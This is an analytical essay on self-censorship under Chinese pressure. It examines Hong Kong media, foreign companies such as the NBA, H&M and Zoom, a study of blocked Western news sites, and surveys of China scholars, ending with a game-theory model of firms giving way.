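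Comparing small digital outlets with larger newspapers helps to separate the effects of financial pressure from those of fear. The Collective, which specialises in long investigations, and The Witness, which reports from the courts, have low costs and have filled part of the gap that Apple Daily left. They work under the same security laws as Ming Pao, so the laws alone cannot account for everything that the larger papers omit. However, officials may tolerate them because their staffs and audiences are small, and it is unclear how long this will last.

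### The government's answer

The Hong Kong government maintains that the constitution and the Basic Law fully protect residents' rights. It says Lai's case had nothing to do with press freedom, because he used journalism as a pretext to ask for foreign sanctions. It also says the court reached its verdict after 156 days of public hearings and 2,220 pieces of evidence. It dismisses the RSF ranking as the work of "a tool for anti-China forces". China's foreign ministry says the security laws "target a very small number of individuals", not law-abiding reporters.

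The government also says that the law restored order, and this is partly true. In 2019 protesters threw petrol bombs and vandalised shops and underground stations, and the police fired thousands of rounds of tear gas. The violence ended, and many residents and businesses were relieved. But the pandemic had already emptied the streets in early 2020, several months before the law, so it is unclear how much of the calm was due to the law. The need to restore order also doesn't explain why officials acted against a cartoonist, a teachers' union or a party that had always opposed violence.

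Lai's long, public trial does more to answer the charge that the government jailed him arbitrarily than the charge that the law is too broad. Even if the judges weighed the evidence carefully, the offence they applied punishes a publisher for asking foreign governments for sanctions, which is legal in most democracies. The foreign ministry is right that few people have faced prosecution. Police arrested a little over 300 people in the first five years, in a city of 7.4 million. However, we would also expect a low number if most people had become careful.

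The surveys are good evidence that journalists in Hong Kong feel less free than before 2020, since two differently designed surveys agree on this and the HKJA score fell for five years in a row. They don't show how many stories editors dropped, or why. To find that out, researchers would need newsroom records or interviews with editors who have left, and it would help to compare the same outlet's coverage of similar events before and after 2020. The government could also test its claim that the laws concern only a very small number of people. If the claim is true, it should have little difficulty publishing clear guidance on what journalists may print about sanctions, independence and the security laws themselves.

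## Why do foreign firms censor themselves to sell in China?

Most foreign firms that avoid offending Beijing could call it a commercial decision, as the banks that stopped advertising in Apple Daily did. Chinese officials can cut a company's sales within hours and deny doing it, while a company that keeps quiet about Taiwan or Xinjiang rarely loses many customers outside China.

### How the pressure arrives

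In *Fasten Your Seatbelts*, Adachi, Brown and Zenglein (2022) collected 123 publicly known cases between February 2010 and March 2022 in which China put economic pressure on foreign governments or companies. They work at MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, and a German industry federation supported the research. Consumer boycotts were the most common measure against companies, used in 56 per cent of those cases. In about a fifth, officials used customs problems, fines, safety inspections and similar measures, which a company can rarely prove are political. About a fifth of all 123 cases were threats that China never carried out.

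A boycott usually begins when state media or a Communist Party body criticises a brand on social media. Chinese celebrities who advertise the brand then cancel their contracts, partly to protect their own careers, and online shops may remove its goods. Officials could stop such a campaign on social media if they wanted to. Sometimes the brand loses only the celebrity, as in 2019, when the singer Lay Zhang dropped Samsung for listing Taiwan and Hong Kong separately from China.

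Adachi and colleagues think Samsung escaped because China needs its chips. They found that China seldom targets firms that bring in key technology or large investments, and that it prefers to target makers of clothes, food and other goods that Chinese companies can replace. If so, a chipmaker should be able to speak fairly freely, yet Intel apologised in December 2021 after a backlash over its opposition to forced labour in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Intel may have underestimated how protected it was. Important firms may also look safe partly because they give way early. The MERICS count can't be used to test these explanations because it leaves out companies that kept quiet to avoid pressure.

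### Airlines and the name of Taiwan

On 25 April 2018 China's aviation regulator wrote to foreign airlines demanding that they stop listing Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau as countries. According to the South China Morning Post's *US, China in fresh row*, airlines that refused faced closer scrutiny and possible demerits on their credit records. Sherry Hsiao reported that the demand covered the airlines' global operations.

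United Airlines passed the Chinese regulator's letter to the White House and said it was a matter for governments. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on China's Political Correctness* (2018) called the demand "Orwellian nonsense" but offered the airlines no help if China punished them. Eighteen of the 44 airlines had complied within about a month, according to Caixin Global's *Foreign Airlines Comply With Beijing's 'Taiwan' Website Demand* (2018), and the regulator gave the rest until 25 July. British Airways, Lufthansa and Air Canada adopted "Taipei, China".

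The American airlines tried a compromise. They listed Taipei with no country, as Korean Air had done, and the chairman of American Airlines called this "a nice solution for everyone". The regulator appeared to have rejected it, McDonald (2018) reported for the Associated Press. By the regulator's count, all 44 airlines had made some changes by the deadline and 40 had done everything it asked (Zhang, 2018, *CAAC*). The other four were American, Delta, Hawaiian and United. That August, United began asking visitors to choose a currency, such as the New Taiwan dollar, instead of a country. Taiwan's foreign ministry thanked the airline (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018).

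The regulator told each airline what to change, so this was closer to censorship than to self-censorship. But the airlines decided how widely to apply the order. China can regulate what an airline shows customers in Shanghai, but the airlines also showed the new destination lists to customers elsewhere, such as a Canadian booking a flight from Toronto to Taipei. U.S. airlines won softer wording by resisting, but they too stopped naming Taiwan as a country.

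### One tweet and the NBA

On 4 October 2019 Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets, a team in the US National Basketball Association (NBA), tweeted an image with the words "Fight for Freedom, Stand with Hong Kong". He soon deleted it. Chinese state television dropped the Rockets' games, sponsors abandoned the team, and its star player, James Harden, apologised. The NBA called it "regrettable" in English that Morey had offended Chinese fans, while its Chinese statement, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), described the league as "deeply disappointed" by his "inappropriate" remarks. A spokesman later said that only the English version was official.

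American politicians of both parties accused the league of giving in. Its commissioner, Adam Silver, then defended Morey's right to speak and said the league would not regulate what players, employees and owners said (Firstpost, *NBA won't apologise for Houston Rockets official's pro-Hong Kong tweet*). More broadcasters and sponsors withdrew. The league went ahead with two exhibition games in China but cancelled press sessions with players and coaches, a decision it described as "independent of Chinese authorities" (News Radio 920 AM, *NBA Cancels Media Availability Ahead Of Final Laker-Nets Game In China*, 2019).

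Joseph Tsai, owner of the Brooklyn Nets and co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, wrote an open letter explaining Chinese anger to Americans. He called the issue "non-negotiable", according to Fortune (2019). Like the Finnish politicians with good Soviet contacts, he could tell his colleagues where the red line was, and he had large business interests in China.

Silver told an audience in New York that Chinese officials and business partners had asked the league to fire Morey. The Associated Press reported that the league refused even to discipline him. China's foreign ministry denied making the request (theScore's *Chinese government denies calling for Morey's firing*). Silver later estimated the losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, and state television kept nearly all games off the air until 2022.

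In October 2025 the Nets and the Phoenix Suns played two games in Macau, the NBA's first in Greater China for six years. *NBA holds court in Macao* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the Rockets themselves played the Dallas Mavericks there a year later to sell-out crowds. League officials say that China has set no conditions on what players and staff may say. *NBA makes tentative return to China as Trump and Xi meet* (Duerden, 2025) quotes Mark Dreyer, who writes about Chinese sport and thinks another such dispute is unlikely because everyone now knows the financial consequences of upsetting Beijing. If he is right, China did not need to set conditions.

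### H&M and Xinjiang cotton

In September 2020 the Swedish clothing company H&M expressed "deep concerns" about reports of forced labour in Xinjiang and said it would stop using cotton grown there. Chinese consumers took little notice for six months. On 22 March 2021 the European Union, the United States and others imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. Two days later the Communist Youth League accused H&M on social media of spreading lies.

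Alibaba removed H&M's products from its sites, including its regional shops in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Asialink's *Facing the ire of 1.4 billion Chinese consumers*. Chinese actors who had advertised the brand ended their contracts, and its shops disappeared from some Chinese map apps. H&M did not apologise, but said it respected Chinese consumers and wanted to keep investing in China.

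In *Chinese Consumer Boycotts May Have Abated*, published by China Observers, Hillevi Pårup, an analyst at the Swedish National China Centre, examines why H&M suffered more than Nike, which had been about as outspoken. She points to Sweden's quarrels with China, including over the exclusion of Huawei from Sweden's 5G network. But China's rivalry with the United States was fiercer, so she gives more weight to H&M's weakness in China. Nike had been there for 40 years and had a strong brand, while H&M was hardly growing and shoppers could easily replace its clothes.

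China had been H&M's fourth-largest market, but within six months it fell out of the top ten. The company closed about 140 shops. Pandemic restrictions also hurt sales, but competitors that could still sell online probably suffered less. H&M returned to Tmall, Alibaba's main shopping site, in August 2022, and many people visited its page to leave angry comments.

### Zoom and the Tiananmen anniversary

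The video-meeting company Zoom is based in California but employs many engineers in China. In September 2019 the Chinese government blocked its service without warning. To get it restored, Zoom agreed to appoint an employee to handle requests from Chinese law enforcement. In May and June 2020 Chinese officials told Zoom about four public online meetings commemorating the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and demanded that it end the meetings and close the hosts' accounts.

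Zoom said it left one meeting alone because nobody from mainland China was taking part. It ended the other three and closed the accounts of the hosts, two of whom lived in the United States and one in Hong Kong. It said it could not block participants by country, so it could keep mainland users out only by ending the meetings for everyone. After protests, Zoom restored the accounts and promised that Chinese requests would no longer affect people outside the mainland.

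That December, US prosecutors charged Xinjiang Jin, the Zoom employee in China who dealt with the Chinese authorities. They alleged that he and others had invented evidence that the hosts were breaking Zoom's rules, for instance by supporting terrorism, so that colleagues in the United States would close the accounts. Zoom dismissed him and admitted that he had passed some user data to Chinese officials. If the charges are true, some of the Americans who closed accounts did not know the request was political. This was neither self-censorship nor ordinary obedience to an order, and a company policy on free speech would not have prevented it.

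### Films that Chinese censors never saw

China limits how many foreign films can earn their studios a share of ticket sales, and officials approve each one. A studio that offends them may lose access for its other films too. In 1998, Disney's chief executive apologised to the Chinese premier for *Kundun*, a film about the Dalai Lama that Disney had released the year before.

*Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020), a report by PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, describes how writers, producers and directors change scripts and delete scenes to suit Chinese censors. Some changes follow a request, but PEN America found that officials can also expect people in Hollywood to make changes "unprompted". The International Campaign for Tibet's *Hollywood censorship of Tibet blasted in PEN America report* quotes this passage with particular concern because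 Tibet has almost vanished from American films.

The study relies heavily on interviews and earlier press reports, so it cannot show how many films changed. The best evidence comes from emails that hackers stole from Sony Pictures in 2014. Sony was planning *Pixels*, a comedy in which aliens attack famous places, and an early script had them blast a hole in the Great Wall. An executive in China wrote that censors might allow this but that it would not help the film's release there. Another advised making such changes in every version, because bloggers would otherwise compare the versions and notice. The finished film does not show the Great Wall being attacked.

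The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied that PEN America was itself censoring Hollywood by telling it what to do (Zhang (2020), in *PEN America imposes double standards of free expression in Hollywood*). The comparison is weak because PEN America cannot keep a film out of cinemas. The Pentagon would have been a better example, since it lends aircraft and ships only to productions whose scripts it accepts.

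### Counting boycotts and apologies

The Swedish National China Centre, which the Swedish government largely funds, counted 90 boycotts of foreign companies by Chinese consumers from 2008 to 2021. According to The Japan Times (2022), 78 of them took place from 2016 onwards, so the average rose from 1.5 a year in the first eight years to 13 a year in the next six. Part of the increase may arise because researchers can find recent campaigns on social media more easily than old ones. According to Chinascope's *Chinese Government Organized Boycotts against Western Companies*, a summary hostile to the Communist Party, American companies faced 27 of the boycotts, Japanese and French companies 11 each, German companies 8 and South Korean companies 6.

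Chinascope attributes the boycotts to the Party. The Swedish researchers were more cautious. They found evidence of state support in nearly a third of cases, though they thought the true share was higher. They had reason to be wary of Beijing, which had put sanctions on their colleague Björn Jerdén in March 2021. Many Chinese people take part willingly. Morning Consult's *What Drives Chinese Consumer Boycotts of Foreign Brands?* found that 43 per cent of Chinese adults said they had boycotted a foreign brand, although some may have said so to look patriotic.

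Nearly half of the companies never apologised in public, and those that did were mostly responding to complaints about territory. More than 80 per cent of firms apologised when the complaint concerned Taiwan, Tibet or Hong Kong, but only about a quarter did so over Xinjiang cotton. Walmart apologised in 2018 for a shop sign that named Taiwan as a product's place of origin, but did not apologise in 2021 when social media users accused it of removing Xinjiang goods. The study suggests that Western customers will forgive a company for calling Taiwan part of China, but not for seeming to excuse forced labour. Some boycotts, such as those of Dolce & Gabbana and Dior, were over accusations of racism or cultural appropriation rather than politics, and apologising for a racist advertisement is not self-censorship.

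### Does giving way pay?

The Swedish study found that public reactions to apologies looked arbitrary. A few well-known cases show why a manager would struggle to learn from them:

| Company | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Marriott, 2018 | Apologised for listing Tibet and Taiwan as countries | Authorities had its Chinese website and app shut for a week |
| Cathay Pacific, 2019 | First defended its staff's freedom of opinion, then reversed | Its chairman left; it warned staff against supporting the protests |
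| NBA, 2019 | Expressed regret but kept Morey | Lost hundreds of millions of dollars; returned in 2025 |
| Hugo Boss, 2021 | Apologised over Xinjiang | Users called it two-faced; no significant drop in sales |
| Burberry, 2021 | Declined to comment | No significant drop in sales |
| H&M, 2021 | Did not apologise | Lost its online shops for 17 months and closed about 140 stores |

It is hard to tell from companies' losses whether apologies work, because companies do not choose their responses at random. A firm facing a mild boycott can say nothing, and one in serious trouble is more likely to apologise, so the apology may look useless even if it helped. *International norms clash with China's consumer nationalism*, a peer-reviewed study, contrasts H&M and the NBA, which held out, with Cathay Pacific and the cosmetics brand Lancôme, which met China's demands. H&M and the NBA lost the most,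 which might suggest that apologies work, but H&M lost its online shops before it had much chance to respond.

Staying silent from the start is a different decision, and usually an easier one. Suppose a company makes 5 per cent of its sales in China, and that criticising conditions in Xinjiang would raise the chance of a severe boycott from 2 to 20 per cent. If such a boycott halved its Chinese sales for two years, speaking out would reduce its expected sales by 18 per cent of one year's Chinese sales, or 0.9 per cent of its worldwide sales. For a company that makes 30 per cent of its sales in China, the figure would be 5.4 per cent. The statement would have to win that much business elsewhere to be worth making, and few customers choose clothes based on the manufacturer's opinions. Pårup advised companies to "try to avoid the public eye altogether".

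Staying silent has protected firms less reliably since then. *China's sanctions gambit* (Bohman, Wong and Ferguson, 2025) describes how China combined its older informal methods with formal sanctions during the 2025 trade war. In February 2025 the commerce ministry put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on its "unreliable entity list" after investigating whether the company was boycotting Xinjiang cotton. PVH had not campaigned on the subject, but its purchasing was enough to get it listed.

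Studios sometimes gain by refusing to censor themselves. In the 2019 trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick*, the hero's jacket lacked the Taiwanese and Japanese flags it had in the original film. The Chinese company Tencent, which had planned to invest, withdrew, and the flags were back when the film opened in 2022. The film was not released in mainland China but still took nearly $1.5 billion worldwide. But few films can count on such a large audience.

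### Customers and employees outside China

Some concessions affect only customers in China. In November 2025 Apple removed two gay dating apps, Blued and Finka, from its Chinese app store on the orders of the internet regulator. Apple helped to carry out censorship inside China, but users elsewhere lost nothing, because by then neither app was available in Apple's other stores. By contrast, the airlines' lists, Sony's script and Zoom's closed accounts changed what people outside China could see or do.

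Employees abroad have also lost jobs or feared for their careers because their companies wanted to keep access to China. In January 2018 Roy Jones, who earned about $14 an hour answering customers' messages for Marriott in Omaha, Nebraska, used the company's account to "like" a Tibetan group's tweet. Marriott, already in trouble in China over its customer survey, fired him. Morey, a senior executive with a famous employer, kept his job, but told ESPN that he had at times thought he "might never work in the NBA again". He also feared for his family's safety, according to CBS Sports' *New 76ers exec Daryl Morey feared his career was over*.

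The effect on others is harder to measure. In October 2019 the American games company Blizzard suspended Ng Wai Chung, a professional player from Hong Kong, for a year and withheld his prize money after he called for the city's liberation in a broadcast interview. After protests, Blizzard halved the ban and returned the money, and said its business in China had not influenced its decision. Security staff at an arena in Philadelphia removed fans who held signs supporting Hong Kong during a basketball game against a Chinese team. Enes Kanter Freedom, an NBA player who criticised China's leaders, lost his place in the league in 2022. He said his politics were the reason, but his play was also declining and teams wanted fewer players of his type. Such cases could make colleagues more careful even if they didn't know which explanation was right.

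### How firms defend themselves

Airlines and technology companies usually appeal to local law. One airline said in 2018 that "we abide by the rules in countries where we operate", according to SBS's *Airlines cave to China's Taiwan name demand* (2018). This is a reasonable defence of what Apple sells in China, since the alternative is to leave. But local law does not explain why a company should follow Chinese rules in Canada, or dismiss a man in Nebraska. China also expects more than legal compliance. Its foreign ministry said that foreign businesses were welcome if they respected "the feelings of the Chinese people", which no statute defines, as Arab News' *China applauds airlines for changing 'Taiwan' references* reports.

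The safety of employees is a better reason for caution, because an executive who speaks out in New York may put staff in China in danger. Chinese police reportedly questioned Marriott executives in 2018. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees, who were released only in 2025. But this concern justifies staying quiet more than apologising, and firms seldom say which employees were at risk. A company could also reduce the danger by keeping fewer vulnerable staff in China.

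Managers also have duties to shareholders. Alexander Wolf, an economist and former US diplomat, told the South China Morning Post in 2018 that airlines had no reason to put American foreign policy before their investors. Wang Yi-kai, a Taiwanese activist, argued in the same article that each concession would encourage the next demand. A MERICS finding partly supports Wang: after 2018, Beijing's red lines expanded beyond sovereignty and security to include its international image and the treatment of Chinese companies abroad. But Beijing was also growing stronger and might have demanded more anyway.

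Finally, companies claim their presence does good. Dreyer thinks basketball can build goodwill between Americans and Chinese when their governments are quarrelling. LinkedIn, the professional network, made the argument most explicitly when it entered China in 2014, saying that it disagreed with censorship but that its absence would deny Chinese professionals a way to connect with the world. It probably did help many of them for several years. By 2021 it was hiding the profiles of foreign journalists and academics from Chinese users, and that October it announced it would close the service, citing a more difficult environment and stricter requirements. Its last product there, a job-search app without a news feed, shut in 2023.

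## Does access to China change what free newspapers and scholars say?

Several British and American news sites used harsher language about China after losing access to it, so some of them had probably been holding back. But the change was modest, and it was smallest at the newspapers that had invested most in Chinese readers. Scholars also adjust, more often by changing how they describe their work in China than by changing what they publish elsewhere.

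The effect of access is hard to measure because coverage also affects access. China blocked the New York Times in 2012 after the paper reported on the wealth of leaders' relatives. If blocked newspapers are more critical of China than those it admits, that may only mean that China blocks its critics. A researcher needs outlets that lost access for reasons unrelated to their coverage.

### Six blocked news sites

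Chen and Han, two economists, think they found such a case in May 2019. Trade talks with the United States had just collapsed, and the Chinese government wanted to limit discussion of the reasons. It closed or blocked many websites, including Wikipedia and a Chinese financial news site. It also blocked the Washington Post, NBC News, the Huffington Post, Breitbart News, the Guardian and the Daily Mail. Chinese internet users searched for these six outlets more often than for those it did not block, so Chen and Han argue that the government chose them for their prominence.

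They compared the six with 18 American and British outlets whose status did not change between January 2018 and April 2020. China had blocked four of the 18 before 2018 and, by their count, none of the other 14. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. They needed a comparison group because coverage of China became harsher in both groups after May 2019. In 47,711 news articles that used China-related words at least three times, the average tone score fell by 0.274 at the 18 outlets and by 0.394 at the six. The extra fall of 0.120 is a first estimate of the block's effect. It is accurate only if the six would have changed as much as the 18 without the block.

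The estimate rose to 0.155 when Chen and Han controlled for each outlet's usual tone, the month, the newspaper section, and each article's length and number of references to China. These figures come from their January 2025 manuscript. The final version of *The Media and Foreign Powers* went to press at the Economic Journal that December, with the same main findings in its abstract.

### How a computer scored the tone

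The scores come from software that recorded which words appeared near each other in more than a million articles. It gave each word a list of 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. A word's score is its total similarity to 100 clearly positive words, such as "excellent", minus its total similarity to 100 clearly negative ones, such as "terrible". An article's score is the average score of its words, ignoring very common ones like "the". Four native English speakers also rated 100 of the articles, and those they rated more positive tended to score higher.

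The score measures how gloomy an article's wording is, not how critical it is of the government. A New York Times report on a case of plague in China scored −2.28, and one about a theatre director's return to the country scored 1.58. A newspaper can therefore lower its average by reporting more bad news.

The six blocked outlets averaged −0.73, while China Daily, the government's English-language newspaper, averaged 0.44. Chen and Han describe the effect of the block as about 15 per cent of this gap of 1.17, though it is nearer 13 per cent. The effect is about a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much the six outlets' articles varied, so a regular reader would probably not have noticed it.

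### Which subjects changed

Chen and Han used a program that groups words that tend to occur together to sort the articles into 12 subjects. The table shows how the six changed relative to the other outlets:

| Subject | Tone | Articles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and growth | No clear change | No clear change |
| Trade | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chinese companies | No clear change | No clear change |
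| US affairs | No clear change | About 2 more |
| Human rights | 0.116 lower | About 2 more |
| Hong Kong protests | 0.108 lower | About 4 more |
| North Korea, Taiwan and Russia | 0.127 lower | No clear change |
| Social issues | 0.123 lower | No clear change |

This is roughly what one would expect if editors had been careful about subjects that anger Beijing. The apparent exception is trade, which had only just become sensitive. Foreign journalists had hardly noticed the change, so they had no reason to soften their trade coverage before the block.

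The extra articles are weaker evidence than the change in tone, because the Hong Kong protests began in June 2019, just after the block, and the Guardian would have covered them far more than the Miami Herald even without the block. But the protests do not explain the overall result. When Chen and Han left out every article that mentioned Hong Kong, the effect was slightly larger, at 0.166.

The tone of 6,883 opinion pieces did not change either. Chen and Han attribute this to the convention that they express their authors' views, which gives editors less reason to soften them. But the NBA lost its Chinese broadcasts over one employee's tweet, so editors could not have counted on Beijing to respect that convention.

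### How solid is the result?

The tone of the six blocked outlets and that of the others moved together in all but one of the 16 months before May 2019, which suggests that China did not block the six because they were already getting harsher. The six were then clearly harsher than the others in nine of the next eleven months. Their coverage of Russia and Iran did not diverge from that of the other outlets, so they had not simply become harsher about authoritarian governments in general.

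The estimate would also be too large if the block had frightened the 14 unblocked outlets into softening their coverage. Chen and Han compared those 14 with the four that China had blocked years earlier and found no sign of such softening. But most of the 14 were American city newspapers or other outlets with little following in China, so punishing one newspaper might still frighten others with more readers there.

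The small number of outlets is a more serious problem. Articles in the same newspaper share editors and house style, so 47,711 articles from 24 outlets carry much less information than the same number of independent articles. By the usual calculation, an effect this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A method designed for small numbers of groups gave about 2 per cent. When Chen and Han repeatedly reassigned the "blocked" label to outlets at random, an effect at least as large appeared about 7 per cent of the time.

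They also repeated the analysis 24 times, leaving out one outlet each time. The result mostly held, and they considered it robust. Without the Daily Mail, however, the effect fell to 0.084, and chance would produce one at least that large about 9 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. Almost half of the estimate therefore depends on one tabloid. In 2016 the Daily Mail's website agreed to exchange articles with the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. If that exchange lapsed after the block, the site's tone could have fallen without any reporter writing differently.

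### Was it self-censorship?

The outlets with the most to lose from the block changed their tone least after it. Of the six, only the Guardian and the Washington Post published in Chinese. Chen and Han's figures imply that the block lowered the tone of outlets with Chinese-language services by about 0.05, compared with 0.18 for those without. If editors had been protecting their access, the outlets with the most to lose should have held back most beforehand and changed most once they were blocked.

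An earlier version of the study, *Do the Media Bow to Foreign Economic Powers?* (Chen and Han 2022), used this pattern to reject the idea that newspapers were retaliating, since those that had lost most reacted most mildly. The pattern is at least as strong evidence against self-censorship. However, the two newspapers may still have been hoping to return, and a newspaper with such hopes would stay careful even after losing access. In 2017, five years after the New York Times was blocked in China, Craig Smith, who had run its business there, wrote that its Chinese audience would grow rapidly once restrictions were relaxed.

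The 2025 version leaves more room for other explanations. Blocked outlets may have spent less on reporting from China and relied more on outside commentary, which tends to be more emotional. The Guardian and the Washington Post would then have changed less because they had more staff and contacts. Outlets with Chinese-language services also kept a steadier tone when the pandemic disrupted reporting in 2020. But blocking a website does not remove its reporters from Beijing, and a shortage of reporters should have affected business news too.

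The outlets may also have begun writing for Western readers who wanted harsher coverage. Chen and Han's estimate barely changed when they accounted for how often people in China searched for each outlet and how often people in Britain and America searched for its China coverage, although searches are only a rough guide to readership. They also doubt that anger explains the result, because anger should have faded and the effect lasted until the data ended, but eleven months may be too short to tell.

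Self-censorship best explains why tone changed only on sensitive subjects, though lost resources better explain which outlets changed. Both may have contributed, as Chen and Han acknowledge. The study cannot show which tone was more accurate, since newspapers can exaggerate problems as well as play them down.

### The Bloomberg investigation

A leaked recording from Bloomberg, the financial news and data company, gives more direct evidence of an editor weighing access. In 2012 its reporters investigated the wealth of Xi Jinping's family, shortly before he became China's leader. The Chinese ambassador warned executives not to publish, according to Nieman Lab, but Bloomberg did. Edward Wong of the New York Times told WNYC Studios that officials then ordered state-owned companies to drop their subscriptions to Bloomberg's data terminals, its main business.

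The next investigation was about Wang Jianlin, one of China's richest businessmen, and his ties to the families of top officials. Fact-checkers and company lawyers had reviewed it, according to *Bloomberg's folly* in the Columbia Journalism Review. In late October 2013 the editor-in-chief, Matthew Winkler, held a conference call with the reporters, and NPR (2020) later obtained a recording. Winkler said the story would lead the Party to "completely shut us down and kick us out of the country". Employees told the New York Times that he had compared holding the story back to the restraint foreign bureaus had shown so that they could keep reporting from Nazi Germany. They also said that Bloomberg had dropped a second story, about officials' children who worked for foreign banks.

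Bloomberg denied killing the stories, and Winkler told the New York Times that they were "active and not spiked". Several employees said that he was mainly worried about keeping reporters in China, not about sales. That worry is reasonable, because an expelled bureau loses most of its sources and cannot report later stories. But the next March the company's chairman, Peter Grauer, said that, given the size of the Chinese market, Bloomberg should have reconsidered articles that strayed from business news.

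Bloomberg's denial is hard to believe now, because it never published the Wang story. Days after the dispute became public, Bloomberg suspended Michael Forsythe, one of the lead reporters. He moved to the New York Times, which published his investigation of Wang in April 2015. China had already blocked the Times's website, so the paper had less to lose, though it still needed visas for its correspondents. The recording is strong evidence of Winkler's reasons, but only for one story. Editors rarely explain such decisions on tape, so nobody knows how typical this one was.

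### Cambridge University Press and *The China Quarterly*

In August 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked access in China to 315 articles and book reviews from *The China Quarterly*, a leading academic journal. They covered subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square protests, and some dated from the 1960s. A government agency had threatened to block the publisher's whole site, according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge University Press removes journal articles under Chinese pressure* (2017). The instruction to block the articles came through a Chinese import agency, and the journal's editor, Tim Pringle, said he and his colleagues had not consented.

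IFEX (2017), a network of free-expression groups, reports that more than 1,000 scholars signed a petition in protest. Within days the Press restored the articles and made them free to read (Goldkorn 2017, *Cambridge University Press stands up to censorship orders*). The University of Cambridge, which owns the Press, said the block had been a temporary measure to protect Chinese readers' access to the vast majority of the Press's journal articles. It said it had reversed the block to uphold academic freedom.

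The Press was obeying an explicit order, so this was censorship rather than self-censorship. People outside China could still read everything, just as they could still download the dating apps that Apple removed from its Chinese store. The Press had a reasonable argument, since a complete block would have denied Chinese scholars far more than 315 articles. But if the block on those articles had lasted, authors who wanted Chinese readers would have known which subjects to avoid.

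### What scholars say they avoid

Scholars of China need visas, archives and people willing to talk to them. In September 2018 a Washington Post editorial claimed that America's leading experts on China often kept silent for fear of visa denials, nervous university administrators and harm to Chinese colleagues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2018) responded by asking for the evidence and pointing to a new survey by two of its fellows. That survey, reported in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019), covered 562 social scientists who studied China but worked outside the mainland.

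About 9 per cent of the scholars surveyed said that Chinese authorities had questioned them in the previous ten years, often calling it an invitation to tea. About 5 per cent had had trouble getting a visa, and 12 people, or 2 per cent, believed that China had banned them. Sixty-seven per cent thought their research was sensitive, although most had received no direct indication of this and were guessing where the limits were. Officials were also more likely to approach a scholar's Chinese colleague or friend than the scholar, which made scholars worry about causing trouble for others.

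Seventy per cent of the scholars surveyed agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field, but far fewer had changed their own research. The most common precaution was to describe a project in different words while in China, which is not self-censorship if the scholar then publishes everything abroad. Dropping a project usually is self-censorship, although many respondents said they held back to protect people in China, not themselves. Twenty per cent said political pressure from China strongly affected their research and publications, compared with 41 per cent for tenure and promotion and 35 per cent for funding.

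A survey of published scholars misses people who left the field or chose another country to study. It also cannot count articles that were never written, as one respondent pointed out. Fewer than 30 per cent of those invited took part, so the results could be too high or too low, as with the surveys of Hong Kong journalists.

The pandemic then closed China to most foreign researchers until the end of 2022. In *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024), Truex doubted that the survey's conclusions still held, because scholars no longer knew where the boundaries were. He also called it a "false narrative" that the field as a whole was guilty of self-censorship. He was defending his own profession, but his figures support him here, since most respondents had neither dropped a project nor made one less sensitive.

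*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 362 China scholars in Japan, conducted in March 2025 with many of the same questions.

| Scholars who reported | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing their research in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Making a project less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
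| Abandoning a project because it was sensitive | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Censorship of their publications in China | 18% | 14.4% |
| Approaches by the authorities to their Chinese contacts | 12% | 7.7% |
| Response rate | 28.6% | 63.1% |

The lower Japanese figures do not mean that China became more relaxed between 2018 and 2025. Almost half of the Japanese sample worked in history, literature or philosophy, and scholars of literature and philosophy reported few problems. The high response rate probably also brought in people with no problems to report. Ito and colleagues mention another difference, that about half of the earlier respondents were Chinese citizens, but this seems to be a mistake, because Greitens and Truex's own breakdown implies about one in eight.

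Chinese pressure also reached scholars in Japan. One political scientist reported that a Chinese diplomat had listed places the scholar had visited and people the scholar had met, and had complained about the scholar's public statements in Japan. Since 2013 China has detained several scholars from Japanese universities, and others have gone missing there. About a third of respondents said these cases had influenced their choice of topic, and a similar share said they had influenced their methods.

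The effect on students may last longest. Among scholars who supervised graduate students, 43.2 per cent had encouraged students to consider political sensitivity when choosing a topic, or to reconsider one they had proposed. The figure was above 55 per cent in politics and law and in sociology and anthropology. Some supervisors adjusted their advice depending on whether a student, often a Chinese citizen, planned to return to China. Caution is sensible for someone who will have to live there, but it also means that fewer young specialists will know the subjects Beijing least wants studied.

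## What limits the damage, and can it be undone?

Firms and governments often give way to a stronger power because a rival would otherwise take their place. Rules that also bind the rivals can remove that reason, though they work better for trade than for speech. Repairing the damage is slow. Finland changed its governments and its constitution within ten years of Kekkonen's resignation, but some habits of caution lasted another thirty years.

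### Two firms and one market

Suppose two clothing companies sell in a country whose government asks each of them to drop a supplier it dislikes. If both refuse, the government punishes them mildly because it still wants their goods, and each earns 8. If both give way, each earns 10 but loses 4 because the supplier was good and customers elsewhere object, which leaves 6. If only one gives way, it takes most of the other's business and earns 15, which leaves 11 after the same loss. The company that refused earns 2.

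| | B refuses | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 11 |
| **A gives way** | A earns 11, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A and B each earn more by giving way, whatever the other does. Both therefore give way and earn 6, although they would have earned 8 if both had refused.

A law that fines any company for giving way can solve this. A fine of more than 4 makes refusal the better choice whatever the other company does, but if the authorities catch only one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 20. The companies could also manage without a law if they expected to face the same choice repeatedly and each stopped refusing once the other had given way. With these payoffs, that works if the chance of another round is always at least 60 per cent. But each company has to know whether the other gave way, and it can't tell when a rival has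 decided not to make a statement.

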